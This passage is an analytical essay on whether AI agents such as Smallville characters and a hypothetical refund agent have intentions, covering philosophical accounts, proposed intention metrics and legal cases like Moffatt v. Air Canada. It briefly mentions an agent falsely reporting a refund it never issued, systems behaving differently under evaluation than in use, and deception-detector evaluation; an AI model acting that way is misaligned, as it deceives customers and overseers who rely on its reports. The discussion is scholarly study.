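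Isabella's plans are closer to what Anscombe had in mind. Anscombe described a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. Isabella's memory stream contains sentences like those in the list and sentences like those in the notes. When the stove interferes with breakfast, she makes breakfast again, so her plan works like the shopping list. If an interviewer asks what she will be doing at 10 tomorrow, her answer can come from a plan that will help make it true.

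Her explanations may still be false. She once told an interviewer that Sam, a candidate for mayor, would make an announcement the next day, although she and Sam had never discussed one. A model that can make up an announcement can presumably also invent reasons for her actions. People invent reasons for their actions too, but they usually know what they are doing when they act.

Zhang and Varshney conclude more firmly that an AI system's explanations only simulate giving reasons, because the system isn't conscious and can't share a world of meaning with the listener. They assume that lack of consciousness more than they argue for it, and consciousness isn't among the three criteria. They also argue that someone who lets an AI tool shade his drawing may have no answer when a friend asks why he shaded it that way. This point about users applies even if they are wrong about machines. The shop's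 manager would be in the same position as the user if a customer asked why "the shop" had refused her.

### Bratman: plans as commitments

Michael Bratman's work underlies the BDI scheme that Nowaczyk used. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman asked what an intention adds to a desire. A person can want to spend Friday at the beach and also want to finish a report that day, but she can't rationally intend both if she believes she can do only one. Once she has settled on the report, she plans around it, as the manager with the backlog of complaints did, and doesn't reopen the question without a reason. Her plans also have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs.

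In Smallville, twelve characters heard about Isabella's party and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three mentioned conflicts. The other four told interviewers that they were interested but had made no plan to go, so they had something like a desire without an intention. Isabella, by contrast, invited people, gathered materials and recruited Maria to help decorate the café. An intention should also rule out some other actions, as Klaus's plan to eat at noon ruled out a second lunch at 12:30.

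It is less clear how well the plans resist reconsideration. The software prompts the model at every time step to choose whether the character continues or reacts, so a plan lasts only as long as the outputs favour continuing. A person who asked herself every few minutes whether to keep a promise wouldn't seem very committed to it. Isabella was also easily swayed. Other characters suggested turning her party into a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she rarely said no. Over time, she came to say she was interested in English literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the model's training had made the characters too cooperative. Still, the party took place at the planned time.

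Consistency sometimes failed as well. Tom, who works at the pharmacy, told an interviewer that he wasn't sure there was a party, but had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The software had retrieved one memory and missed another. People have lapses like this, and Bratman's consistency requirement is a standard they can fall short of. A better test would be to point out the conflict to Tom and see whether he revised his plan.

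Bratman's account fits Smallville best of the three so far, and the fit shows that something in the software performs many of the functions of an intention. But he was describing what planning adds to creatures who already have beliefs and desires, so the fit doesn't show whether the sentences in the file are beliefs or desires.

### Dennett: prediction as the test

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that a thing will work as its designer meant it to, as they do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, they treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance, and he didn't think there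 was a further question about whether such a system really had intentions.

Assuming that Isabella has desires helps to predict and explain her behavior. Anyone who assumes that she wants breakfast and doesn't want a fire can predict what she will do about the stove, but nobody could predict it by following the model's arithmetic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that without the goal of holding a party, little would connect her many conversations or explain why the party gradually took shape.

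The intentional stance works less well for the four interested guests and for the characters who walked into shops after closing time. The design stance is better for Tom's muddle, because someone who knows how the software retrieves memories can see how he might remember an appointment at a party but forget the party. Dennett could accept this, since he expected people to change stance when a prediction fails.

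There is some dispute about how much Dennett was claiming. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is like. But Dennett also wrote that a system whose behaviour the stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", which makes the stance more than a convenient fiction. On that reading, Isabella has intentions if treating her as though she has them predicts her behaviour well enough, and there is no deeper fact to discover.

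### Borrowed meaning

John Searle thought there was a deeper fact. The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because people use it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and Searle contrasted it with the intrinsic intentionality of a person's thoughts. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. If he was right, "the stove is burning" in Isabella's file means something only to the people who read it.

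Freire and colleagues retell a related argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a brilliant octopus listens in on the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It can keep up a plausible conversation until a reply depends on circumstances it has never been able to observe.

The standard reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Dennett gave a more radical reply, denying that anyone's meanings are intrinsic. A vending machine built to recognise American quarters enters a certain state when someone inserts one. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size also works, that state comes to mean that the machine has received the local coin. The state's meaning depends on the job it does, and Dennett thought that human thoughts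 got their meanings in a similar way, from natural selection.

Freire and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal record of the board, and its moves changed when the experimenters altered that record. So a system trained only on sequences of symbols can acquire states that track a situation and guide what it does. This weakens the suggestion that such a system contains only word patterns, but Searle would have said that the man in the room could keep a record of a board too.

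In one respect, Smallville is an easier case than the octopus's. Isabella's stove is only an entry in a database, and the software sends her each change to that entry directly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that people placed in a simulation would still have beliefs. But those people might bring concepts they had acquired outside it, whereas Isabella has only ever existed in Smallville.

### Goals set from outside

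Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. In his view, AI systems have none of these. He argues that people set the systems' "intentions" from outside, and that the systems behave deterministically except for randomness that developers deliberately add.

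He could cite an example from Smallville, where a user can speak to a character as its "inner voice". When a user did this to tell John, the pharmacist, that he was going to run for office against Sam, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

But a goal's origin can't by itself settle whether a character intends it. A clerk told by her manager to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday can come to intend it, and nobody chooses their own first desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a narrower condition, using the example of a marionette. The puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement, so the marionette has no beliefs or desires, however lifelike it looks. By this standard, John's candidacy looks like the user's doing, but telling his family does not, because the user hadn't thought about that. Nobody at Stanford decided that Isabella should ask Maria to help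 decorate, either.

The condition also causes trouble for Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own argument. They apply it to a novelist who works out what each of her characters would do, and conclude that the characters have no beliefs or desires, because her thoughts explain their actions. In Smallville, the language model fills the novelist's role, since it is prompted with a description of John and a question about how he should react. If the model has thoughts about John, they seem to explain his actions in the same way. If it has none, it is unclear where John's own thoughts would come from. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the model is part of John, since they compare it to his cerebral cortex. That reply is reasonable, but the same model runs all 25 characters, whereas a cortex normally belongs to one person.

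Rehak's point about determinism is weaker. List (2025) replies in *Can AI systems have free will?* that a system can have one possible future at the level of its circuits and several at the level of its goals, because describing it by its goals leaves out most of the detail that determines the outcome. Nor has anyone shown that human brains are nondeterministic. Rehak's claim that internal representations "are not present at all" is also hard to reconcile with the Othello experiment.

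### Inconsistency and role-play

A refund agent that treats identical claims differently from day to day doesn't seem to intend much. List considers a similar worry about language models, which can give different users incompatible answers. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs about the world might help a model predict text, so training could produce states that function as beliefs. They think that whether training has done so is largely an empirical question. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that a language model alone may not have desires stable enough to make it an agent. Their argument relies on the files, which keep a single character's goals stable from day to day, though Isabella's taste for literature suggests that they do so imperfectly.

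Another explanation for the inconsistency is that the model is playing parts. Freire and colleagues endorse a proposal by Shanahan and colleagues to describe a model's dialogue as role-play. An actor playing Hamlet intends to say the lines, but not to kill the king. Similarly, a model that generates Isabella's invitations needn't want a party.

This is a good reason not to credit the model with its characters' goals. It is a weaker reason to deny that Isabella has goals, if she consists of the model and her files together. Whether the goals are real also makes little difference to anyone affected by what the character does. If a refund agent playing a helpful clerk uses the payment system to issue a $40 refund, the customer receives real money. To predict what the agent will do next, the shop needs to know which character it is playing and what that character wants.

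### Consciousness and having something at stake

Some objectors hold that only a being with experiences can have intentions. Few experts think that current AI systems have experiences. Freire and colleagues report a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI systems were conscious, and 82.42% rejected it or leaned against it. The survey predates Smallville. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024.

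Those figures matter only if intention requires consciousness. List thinks it doesn't, because others can identify goal-directed action from outside, while consciousness is a matter of what it is like to be the subject. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue similarly that if intelligent aliens arrived, people could learn what the aliens believed and wanted before knowing whether they felt anything. The two philosophers also think it an open question whether language agents are conscious. On one theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the mind broadcasts it to many other systems within it, and they suggest that Smallville's memory stream may already do something similar.

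A related objection is that nothing matters to Isabella. She makes breakfast, but nothing in her design makes her hungry if she misses it. Some theorists of consciousness put great weight on metabolism and self-maintenance, and a text file has neither. But people can intend to do things in which they have no personal stake, such as finishing a stranger's abandoned crossword. The objection seems to give more reason to doubt that Isabella cares about breakfast than to doubt that she is trying to make it.

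### Usefulness as evidence

List accepts much of Dennett's method but uses it differently. For Dennett, a system is an agent if people can explain it well by treating it as one. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, so they could succeed for a system that isn't an agent or fail for one that is. If people have to mention a system's goals and beliefs to explain it, they have a reason to think it really has them, just as physicists have a reason to believe in gravity because their best explanations mention it.

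List counts a system as an agent that makes choices only if explaining it that way is clearly better than the alternatives. He excludes chess computers and thermostats. A rule that assigns a move to every position describes a chess computer as well as saying that it wants to protect its queen, and an engineer can explain a thermostat as a switch. With people, he says, explanations that mention their choices are often indispensable. He would say the same of an AI system too complex to explain in practice without mentioning goals.

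That last step is the weakest part of his argument, because whether an explanation is feasible depends on who is giving it. If a new tool let engineers follow every calculation in the model, the goals would no longer be indispensable, even though the system had not changed. Physicists have more reason to believe in gravity than the difficulty of explaining things without it.

List has a better argument in his account of causal control. In his example, he raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes, and many slightly different brain states would have led to the same vote. Even with a perfect brain scan, the intention would be the more informative explanation. He proposes that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances.

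Smallville is unusually well suited to these tests because its characters' goals are sentences that an experimenter can delete. She could remove the party from Isabella's starting paragraph and see whether any invitations went out, then restore it and change the other characters. If the invitations depended on that sentence and not on the other characters, she would have good evidence that the goal controlled the behavior. List says there are good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. His main subject is free will, which also requires alternatives to choose from, and he doesn't try to settle whether any current system has it.

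Freire and colleagues conclude the opposite, finding no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. They emphasise that people make such attributions with little prompting. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described a chase and an escape. In the 1960s, users credited ELIZA, a simple chatbot, with empathy, which suggests that fluent conversation is poor evidence of a mind.

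The warning is sound, but it applies less to List than to a user impressed by a chatbot. List doesn't appeal to how readily people see intentions, and the triangles would fail his test because the animators' choices explain the film better. Freire and colleagues also concentrate on conversational systems, which may lack Isabella's stored plans. They accept the idea of an "agentic tool", which pursues specified goals with some autonomy but without human-like intentions, and this is close to functional intent. Both sides can therefore say that Isabella is pursuing the goal of holding a party, but they disagree about whether this is evidence of anything more.

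### Degrees, evidence and yes-or-no answers

Dennett's account makes intention a matter of degree, since the intentional stance can predict a system's behaviour more or less well. For List, agency is a real feature of a system, so people can be wrong about it even with good evidence, and it can be richer in some systems than in others. Bratman's conditions can also be partly met, because an agent can keep to a plan through more or less temptation to reconsider it, and Isabella keeps to hers through some. Eric Schwitzgebel, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention, counts experiences among the things that make up a belief, so he would treat a system that behaves and reasons like a believer but feels nothing as a borderline case.

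Davidson and Anscombe each offer a yes-or-no test that applies to one action at a time. Davidson's is whether a reason caused the action in the right way, and Anscombe's is whether the question "why?" applies to it. Isabella might turn off the stove for a reason but acquire her interest in literature without one. The answer can also change with the description of the action, as it did with the light and the burglar. On these accounts, asking whether the refund agent "has intentions" is too general to be useful. The shop would have to ask whether the agent refused this customer for a reason, and under what description.

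Searle thinks a system as a whole either has intentions or doesn't, however well it behaves. The man in his Chinese room gives perfect answers but understands nothing. An engineer who agrees with Searle can still delete a goal from the refund agent's instructions, compare what the agent does with and without it, and use the result to predict what will happen when the payment service fails. Researchers have tried to turn such comparisons into numerical measures, but she would say they measure only functional intent.

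## Two attempts to measure intention from behaviour

In the older BDI systems, an engineer could look up a program's intentions in its code. A system that has learned its behaviour from data has no such entries, so an investigator has to infer its aims from what it did. Two recent proposals offer numerical measures for this. The first, from research on verifying autonomous systems, measures how far an agent's behaviour pushed towards a particular outcome. The second, from legal informatics, rates how much a system behaves as if it had intentions at all.

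### Where a policy falls between the best and the worst

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) presents the first method. After an autonomous system has caused harm, the method is meant to help tell an intentional outcome from a negligent design or an accident. Chapter 7 of the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) develops it further. "Intention" there means only the state of the world that an agent plans towards, so it is a kind of functional intent.

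The investigator first needs a Markov decision process. This is a model that lists every state the situation can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent enters the model as a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state. Software can then calculate how likely the agent is to reach a given outcome, and also the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could have achieved. Two formulas follow:

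scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose the outcome is that the shop refuses the customer's claim for the second lamp. At some point in the complaint, the policy best at avoiding a refusal would still lead to one with probability 0.1, because the carrier's records might be missing. The policy best at bringing about a refusal would succeed with probability 0.9, because a member of staff might step in. The refund agent's own policy leads to a refusal with probability 0.7. The agent's scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

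If the range ran only from 0.68 to 0.72 and the agent's probability were 0.71, the quotient would again be 0.75, but the agent could have made little difference. Cano Córdoba therefore uses the scope of agency as the degree of confidence to place in the quotient. For a sequence of states, he averages the scopes and, separately, averages the quotients weighted by scope. If the refund agent scored 0.75 at the first point and 0 at a later one where the scope was 0.04, its weighted quotient would be 0.6 / 0.84, or about 0.71. Its better behaviour at the later point has little effect on the result because the agent could change very little by then.

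In his case study, a quotient of at least 0.75 with an average scope of at least 0.5 is evidence of intentional behaviour. A quotient of 0.25 or less with the same minimum scope is evidence of non-intentional behaviour, and any other result is inconclusive. He calls these thresholds reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in most civil cases.

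### Changing the scenario

The case study simulates a car hitting a pedestrian at a crossing, where a parked truck has blocked the view and a puddle has made the brakes less effective. The model has about 120,000 states. The comparison excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moves would appear very safe.

Along the recorded approach, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope of agency was only 0.18. No driver could have done much to change the outcome on that road, so the collision was little evidence of this driver's intentions. The method then generates counterfactual scenarios, which keep the same sequence of events but change the surroundings, for instance by making the road less slippery, removing the truck, or making the pedestrian more willing to step out. With 20 of these added to the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and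 the scope 0.50, just enough for a verdict of intentional behaviour. The verdict was right, because Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could.

He ran the same analysis on a cautious driver and on a reckless one that ignored pedestrians. The cautious driver scored 0.14. The reckless driver scored 0.53 after 100 scenarios, so the method reached no verdict. Varying the scenario reveals the difference between a reckless driver and one trying to hit someone, because only the latter drives differently when the pedestrian is out of reach. So far, the results show that the method can detect differences that its inventor built into three simple drivers. He says that a more thorough validation would compare its scores with people's judgements of intention.

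Almost none of the information the calculation needs is available for a language-model agent working on the open internet. Nobody can list the states of the internet, or say how likely a stranger is to answer an email, so P_max and P_min have no known values. The agent's policy is also hard to write down, because its next step depends on all the text it has received and may differ when it receives the same text again. Cano Córdoba allows for memory and randomness, but an investigator would have to sample the agent's decisions many times to estimate how likely it is to take each step.

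The shop could get a closer estimate in a sealed test environment. It might run the refund agent on a thousand complaints, then do the same with one version instructed to refuse whenever it can and another instructed to avoid refusing. The three refusal rates would estimate the agent's usual rate and the highest and lowest rates it could reach. But if the two instructed versions weren't very good at their jobs, the shop would underestimate how far the agent could have raised or lowered its refusal rate.

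### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a test that needs no model of the environment. They use "intentionality" to mean purposeful behaviour, and say they are not attributing consciousness or legal personhood to AI. In their view, a system's degree of intentionality depends on design choices such as how long its memory lasts, how far ahead it plans and which tools it can use without asking. Developers could therefore control intentionality if they could measure it.

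Evaluators would give the system planning problems and tasks with tools, interrupt or mislead it along the way, and score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. The mean of the five scores determines its level: level 0 below 1.0, level 1 from 1.0, level 2 from 2.0, level 3 from 3.0 and level 4 from 3.6. Higher levels call for closer oversight. Here are two invented systems:

| Dimension | What a score of 4 requires | First system | Second system |
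|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Robust goals that carry over to new contexts | 4 | 3 |
| Foresight | Reliable forecasts of several possible futures | 1 | 3 |
| Volition | Sustained, self-directed activity | 4 | 3 |
| Temporal commitment | Plans that survive deliberate interference | 4 | 3 |
| Coherence | Consistent reasoning across contexts | 2 | 3 |
| Mean | | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Both systems reach level 3. The first has a foresight score of 1, meaning it predicts only trivial or surface-level consequences, but it starts new steps unprompted and keeps going when someone tries to stop it. The second anticipates delayed effects and is a little easier to divert. Most people would want to supervise the two quite differently.

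Chiappetta and Mahari partly anticipate the problem. Their test reports the five scores along with the level, and they suggest restricting long-running tasks and self-started tool use when a system is persistent but has little foresight. An overseer would have to read the scores as well as the level to notice that combination.

A change for the worse can also lower a system's mean. One of their examples of a design limit is reducing a system's foresight by making it plan less deeply. If an engineer did this to the second system and its foresight fell from 3 to 1, its mean would fall to 2.6. It would drop to level 2 and qualify for lighter oversight because it had become worse at predicting the results of its actions.

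The test is a proposal that nobody has validated, as Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge, and they report no results from a real system. The only score in the paper is roughly 3.0, for a hypothetical system that drafts commercial contracts. The paper doesn't break this score down into the five dimensions. A score of 3.0 is also exactly on a threshold, so one point less on one dimension would lower it to 2.8 and move the system down to level 2. Nobody knows yet whether two evaluators would usually agree to within a point. The paper also acknowledges the risk that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

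### Asking what would have removed the reason to act

Neither score shows the agent's reason for acting. Davidson and Anscombe treated reasons as central to intention, and some computer scientists have tried to do the same mathematically.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an outcome as intended, roughly, if the agent would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. Applying the definition requires a causal model of the situation, the agent's own probabilities, and a utility function, which puts a number on how much the agent values each outcome.

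In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, and his death is worth 100 to Louis. Sibella's death is worth nothing to him, and going to jail is worth −200. Louis intends Rufus's death, because he would have no reason to plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway. Sibella's death is a side effect, because he would still plant the bomb if she were going to die anyway. This test fails if each death is worth 50 to him, because even if one were guaranteed, he would still have a reason to cause the other. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make some alternative at least as good as the chosen action.

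Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition and correct two faults in it. The central condition in their version is:

expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of an alternative policy, with the outcome fixed as the actual policy would have produced it

They illustrate the faults with a video recommender that gains utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which still counts as watching, though the recommender can't influence it. Under the 2018 definition, the intended outcomes are the best ones the agent considers possible. This implies that the recommender intends the watching that happens during sleep, but not the watching that its recommendations cause. Ward and colleagues get the opposite result, because in their definition an agent can't intend what it believes it can't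 affect. The intention quotient also avoids treating the watching during sleep as intended, because where the agent has no influence, the scope of agency is zero and the quotient is undefined.

The quotient does worse with side effects. Ward and colleagues describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. Now suppose his fire has a 0.9 probability of destroying the car, and he could instead have left the car safe or burned it directly, which would certainly have destroyed it. His quotient for destroying the car is 0.9 and his scope of agency is 1, which easily pass the thresholds in the case study.

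A counterfactual scenario could correct this. If Alice had parked down the street, Bob's plan would not have affected her car, and his quotient would have been close to 0. But the thesis's automatic search keeps only scenarios that still end in the harm, so a human investigator would have to think of this one. The Functional Intentionality Test couldn't show which of the two outcomes Bob was after, since he would count as having purpose and foresight either way.

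Even so, Bob may get off too easily under the causal definition, because it covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes side effects that someone knew were almost certain, and Alice, who has lost her car, might reasonably think Bob's knowledge was bad enough.

### Trying the causal test on real systems

Nobody can read a language model's utility function, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test of intention. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. If it does, it intended that outcome. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the far right of the level kept running there even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so it didn't intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in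 many places did change its route.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that the model intended its first answer to get the user medical attention.

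A third demonstration was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result implies that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, it changed more than the outcome. Their proof that the behavioural test matches the underlying definition assumes a system that always responds optimally and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how far language models fit that description.

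*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a further reason for caution. Researchers who study animals can assume drives such as feeding and fleeing, but the drives of language models, if they have any, are disputed. When a chatbot contradicts itself, there is also no obvious way to tell which statement reflects its belief. Agents that take real actions provide better evidence. If the refund agent writes "your refund has been issued" without calling the payment tool, the shop can check the message against the log.

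### Intention, competence and risk

The intention quotient depends on an agent's skill as well as its aim. Cano Córdoba explains that an agent may aim at an outcome but fall short of the best policy because its training stopped early, it has other goals, or its training environment differed from the real one. A car built to hit pedestrians but badly trained might score about 0.5, much like the reckless driver.

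The calculation does contain a measure of risk, the refund agent's 0.7 probability of refusing the customer. A probability of 0.1 was unavoidable, so the agent's policy accounts for the other 0.6. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner begin their measure of blameworthiness with the same subtraction, then reduce the result if the better option would have burdened the agent more. Their measure doesn't require intention. A shop deciding whether to replace the agent would learn more from the 0.7 and the 0.6 than from the quotient of 0.75.

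The Functional Intentionality Test mostly measures competence at pursuing goals. A refund agent with a perfect 4.0 might have the goal of granting refunds or of refusing them. The score also doesn't measure risk, since an agent that can only read records might reach level 4 and do little damage. Chiappetta and Mahari say the thresholds should vary with the setting and its risks, so an overseer needs a separate estimate of what could go wrong.

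The causal test comes closest to measuring intention, because it concerns a named outcome and the reason for pursuing it. It still measures only functional intent, and it is easy to pass. The behavioural version would credit a thermostat with intending to keep a room warm, because it stops heating once something else guarantees the warmth. The result also depends on competence, since a system that fails to notice that the outcome is already guaranteed will carry on and appear not to have intended it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead considers whether causing the outcome is the reason for an algorithm's structure. The answer would probably reveal more about the developers' aims than about the system's.

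How much an overseer needs to know about an agent's intentions depends on what she has to decide. Cano Córdoba imagines a self-driving car that misreads 30 speed-limit signs as 80, and so speeds wherever the limit is 30. His method would find evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to keep to the limit. He replies that for other road users the fault is functionally equivalent to deliberate speeding. That answer is enough for an official deciding whether to take the car off the road, but not for the engineer who has to repair it. A better camera would fix this car, but not one that had learned to speed because speeding got it there sooner. The engineer could tell the two apart by giving both cars the correct limit and seeing which one slowed down.

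## An airline chatbot and a trading program: who is bound by what software does

A court usually has to decide whether the company that deployed a system is legally responsible for what it did, whereas an engineer has to repair the system. In a Canadian case about a chatbot, the tribunal decided this without asking what the software knew or wanted. In a Singaporean case about a trading program, knowledge mattered a good deal, but the judges considered what the programmer knew.

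### Bad advice about a fare

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the bereavement fare, a reduced rate offered after a death in the family, within 90 days of the date of their ticket. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a little over $1,600 in Canadian dollars and applied for the reduced rate within a week. But Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's answer contained a link to a page of the website that stated this policy. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline and Moffatt couldn't agree on a refund.

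*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treats the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a Business Times column by the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, attributes those words to the airline, but they were Rivers's paraphrase. As Rivers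 reported it, the argument would also have freed Air Canada from liability for what its human staff told customers.

Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It couldn't explain why customers should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of the site against another. It also tried to rely on its contract terms without providing a copy. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, $812.02 in total.

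He reached this result without knowing how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada provided no information about it. He used a general description of chatbots as automated systems that respond to a user's input. This one could have been a language model or a list of stock answers. He didn't need to decide whether it understood the question, believed its answer or meant to mislead anyone, because he based his decision on Air Canada's carelessness.

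Rivers also didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper ticket. Air Canada owed damages for bad advice, measured by the missing discount. If the shop's refund agent wrongly told the customer that she could keep using the lamps for a month and still return them, she might have a similar claim, even if the agent couldn't make promises on the shop's behalf. But Rivers didn't say how much care would have been enough, so a company that tests its chatbot thoroughly can't tell from his decision whether it would escape liability.

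The decision is also weak as a precedent. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. In a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024) saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Both descriptions seem fair. The chatbot had only provided information, so Rivers could treat it like a web page.

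### Contracts that nobody read

A system with more tools could do more than give bad advice. Suppose the shop let its refund agent order replacement stock, and the agent bought 500 lamps from a supplier whose software accepted the order without anyone at either company having seen the terms.

Most American states had laws on this long before language models. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law for states to enact, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, without a person reviewing it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, the state's version of UETA's section 14, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms,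 and that an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Maine Legislature enacted the same rules, along with a subsection that says the ordinary law applying to the contract determines its terms.

Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* quotes the official comment, in which the drafters explain that a contract can exist when nobody was paying attention because "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine." So section 14 relies on the intentions of the people who set up the software and put it to work, without attributing intentions to the software itself.

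The drafters, in their definition of electronic agents, called them tools with no will of their own and said that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for its results. Their examples were a bookseller's website that takes orders and a carmaker's computer that orders parts when the information it receives falls within preset limits. But they foresaw programs that might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and devising new instructions. They suggested that courts could interpret the definition to take account of such programs.

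The comment finds intention in the programming and use of a system, but a system that chooses its own steps can do things nobody specifically programmed. Nobody programmed the purchase of 500 lamps, but the shop did use the agent and gave it a tool for buying stock. A court could find the necessary intention in that decision, but it would be an intention to let the agent buy things, which is less specific than an intention to buy 500 lamps.

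### Whether machines can agree

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, objects to treating the output of language models as agreement. Law students learn the "objective" theory of contract, under which a contract depends on what the parties outwardly said and did, whatever they privately thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case they often study, a man couldn't escape the sale of his farm by claiming he had been drunk and bluffing.

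Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. An onlooker would see a deal, so the objective theory seems to require courts to enforce it. Toomey thinks that would be absurd, partly because the words may not mean anything when neither model is trying to communicate. If clouds happened to spell out an offer, nobody would have made one. Searle made a similar point about the words on a shopping list. Toomey also argues that every good reason for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices or protecting those who relied on a promise, depends on what is in people's minds. He concludes that the objective theory is best understood as a rule of evidence. Courts hold people to their words because words are usually the best guide to what people meant, and because people may later lie about their intentions.

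Hoffman, who also teaches contract law, mostly accepts this theory but thinks the example is too easy. Nobody is likely to sue over two models exchanging messages unconnected to any business. He expects disputes to involve companies that authorised a system to act but knew nothing about the particular deal. In one scenario, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that favours the suppliers. On Monday, the company's staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman sees good reasons to enforce such deals. The suppliers have shipped goods, and arguing about each transaction separately would be very expensive. And if "my agent did it, not me" were a defence, companies would take more risks with their agents and disclaim more of the results.

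Toomey could accept much of this. The people who run the lamp supplier have minds, and they relied on the shop's decision to let software place its orders. Protecting them doesn't require believing that the two programs agreed. Toomey also allows that two people can agree to be bound by whatever a model produces, in which case the law enforces their agreement, not the model's. The difficult cases are those where nobody made such an agreement, or where it didn't clearly cover what the software did.

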